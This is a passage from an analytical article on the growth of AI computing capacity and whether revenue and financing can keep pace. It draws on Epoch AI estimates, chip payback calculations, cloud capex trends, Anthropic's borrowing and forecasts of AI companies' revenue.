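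Actual growth has been much faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Signs of further slowing since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which weren't in the sales data yet.

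The total stock of AI computing has grown faster than sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to an earlier Epoch AI series. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock should gradually slow to that rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year between March 2025 and December 2027, which looks too low so far.

If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending has to rise by 92% a year for capacity to grow 2.5-fold annually. That requires hardware that pays back in about nine months with a one-year delay, or in just over a year with a six-month delay. Only the best case for SpaceX's lease meets that requirement, and only if someone keeps paying the same rent for five years. At a rent of $6.89 per chip-hour, a new B300 server could fund growth of about 55% a year after a one-year delay. If the rent fell to $2 after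 six months, the server could fund growth of about 1% a year.

The formula also gives the share of purchases that earnings cover when a company grows faster than its earnings alone could fund. CoreWeave's revenue grew 2.7-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With a payback period of 2.5 years, its earnings should cover 31% of new equipment if the delay is three months, or 15% if it is a year. Excluding changes in prepayments and unpaid invoices, the actual share was 17%, or 26% before interest. The match is encouraging, but one quarter of one company is a weak test.

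For the large cloud companies, profits from older businesses covered the shortfall until recently. Epoch AI found that at five of them, operating cash flow grew about 23% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while capital expenditure grew about 70% a year. At those rates, a company that starts by spending half its operating cash flow on capital expenditure will be spending all of it in about two years.

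Epoch AI projected that the group as a whole would reach that point around the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet in early 2027, and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's fine and inventory purchases, and Meta's stricter way of counting leases, explain some of the difference.

### Will a shortage of money slow the growth?

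Leading AI companies have grown faster than the total supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Its May article put their combined share of the world's working AI computing at 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

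After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even 2.5-fold growth would raise capital expenditure to about $7 trillion in 2030.

*Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has a transformative commercial success by then. Without one, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the computing used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving by 30% a year, yearly additions of computing capacity would take almost nine years to grow tenfold, compared with two and a half years at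 the current pace. Progress would continue, since companies would still be adding chips and improving their methods.

A slowdown in spending might also reduce the revenue that was supposed to pay for more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In the model, this length grows in proportion to computing, partly because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. If the model is right, a shortage of money would slow the improvements that lead customers to pay more. The link between spending and improvement would be weaker if AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, a possibility the model excludes.

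Epoch AI, by contrast, concludes in its study of Anthropic's borrowing that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders supplied the $50 billion before most of the revenue existed, and the companies behind the TPU loan want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Only about an eighth of that loan, $4.5 billion, had no guarantee from Broadcom. That part pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Some investors were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips alone, but they required a higher interest rate.

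By contrast, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in its report on a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which all rent out chips. Both accounts may be right, but for different borrowers. Broadcom's guarantee lets Anthropic's suppliers borrow cheaply, while CoreWeave has found unsecured debt too expensive.

Other forecasters expect more capable models to bring in the revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The index is rising about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow soon and uses 5- to 7-fold a year as its median estimate of the current rate. One author had also become more optimistic about capital spending since December.

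In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel) predicted that Anthropic would use its high margins to invest in new models and extend its lead. Anthropic later reported an operating loss for the third quarter, although it made a profit before stock-based pay and donation charges.

The two sides disagree mainly about how fast revenue will grow. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably take in about $88 billion in 2026. If that grew fivefold each year, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2028, more than the $1.9 trillion of capex that 2.5-fold growth in capacity would require that year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 23% in the three months to October, a rate of 2.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's was flat from September to November. If their combined revenue grew 2.3-fold a year, it would be about $2.5 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of the capex required that year, and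 wouldn't match the required capex until about 2036.
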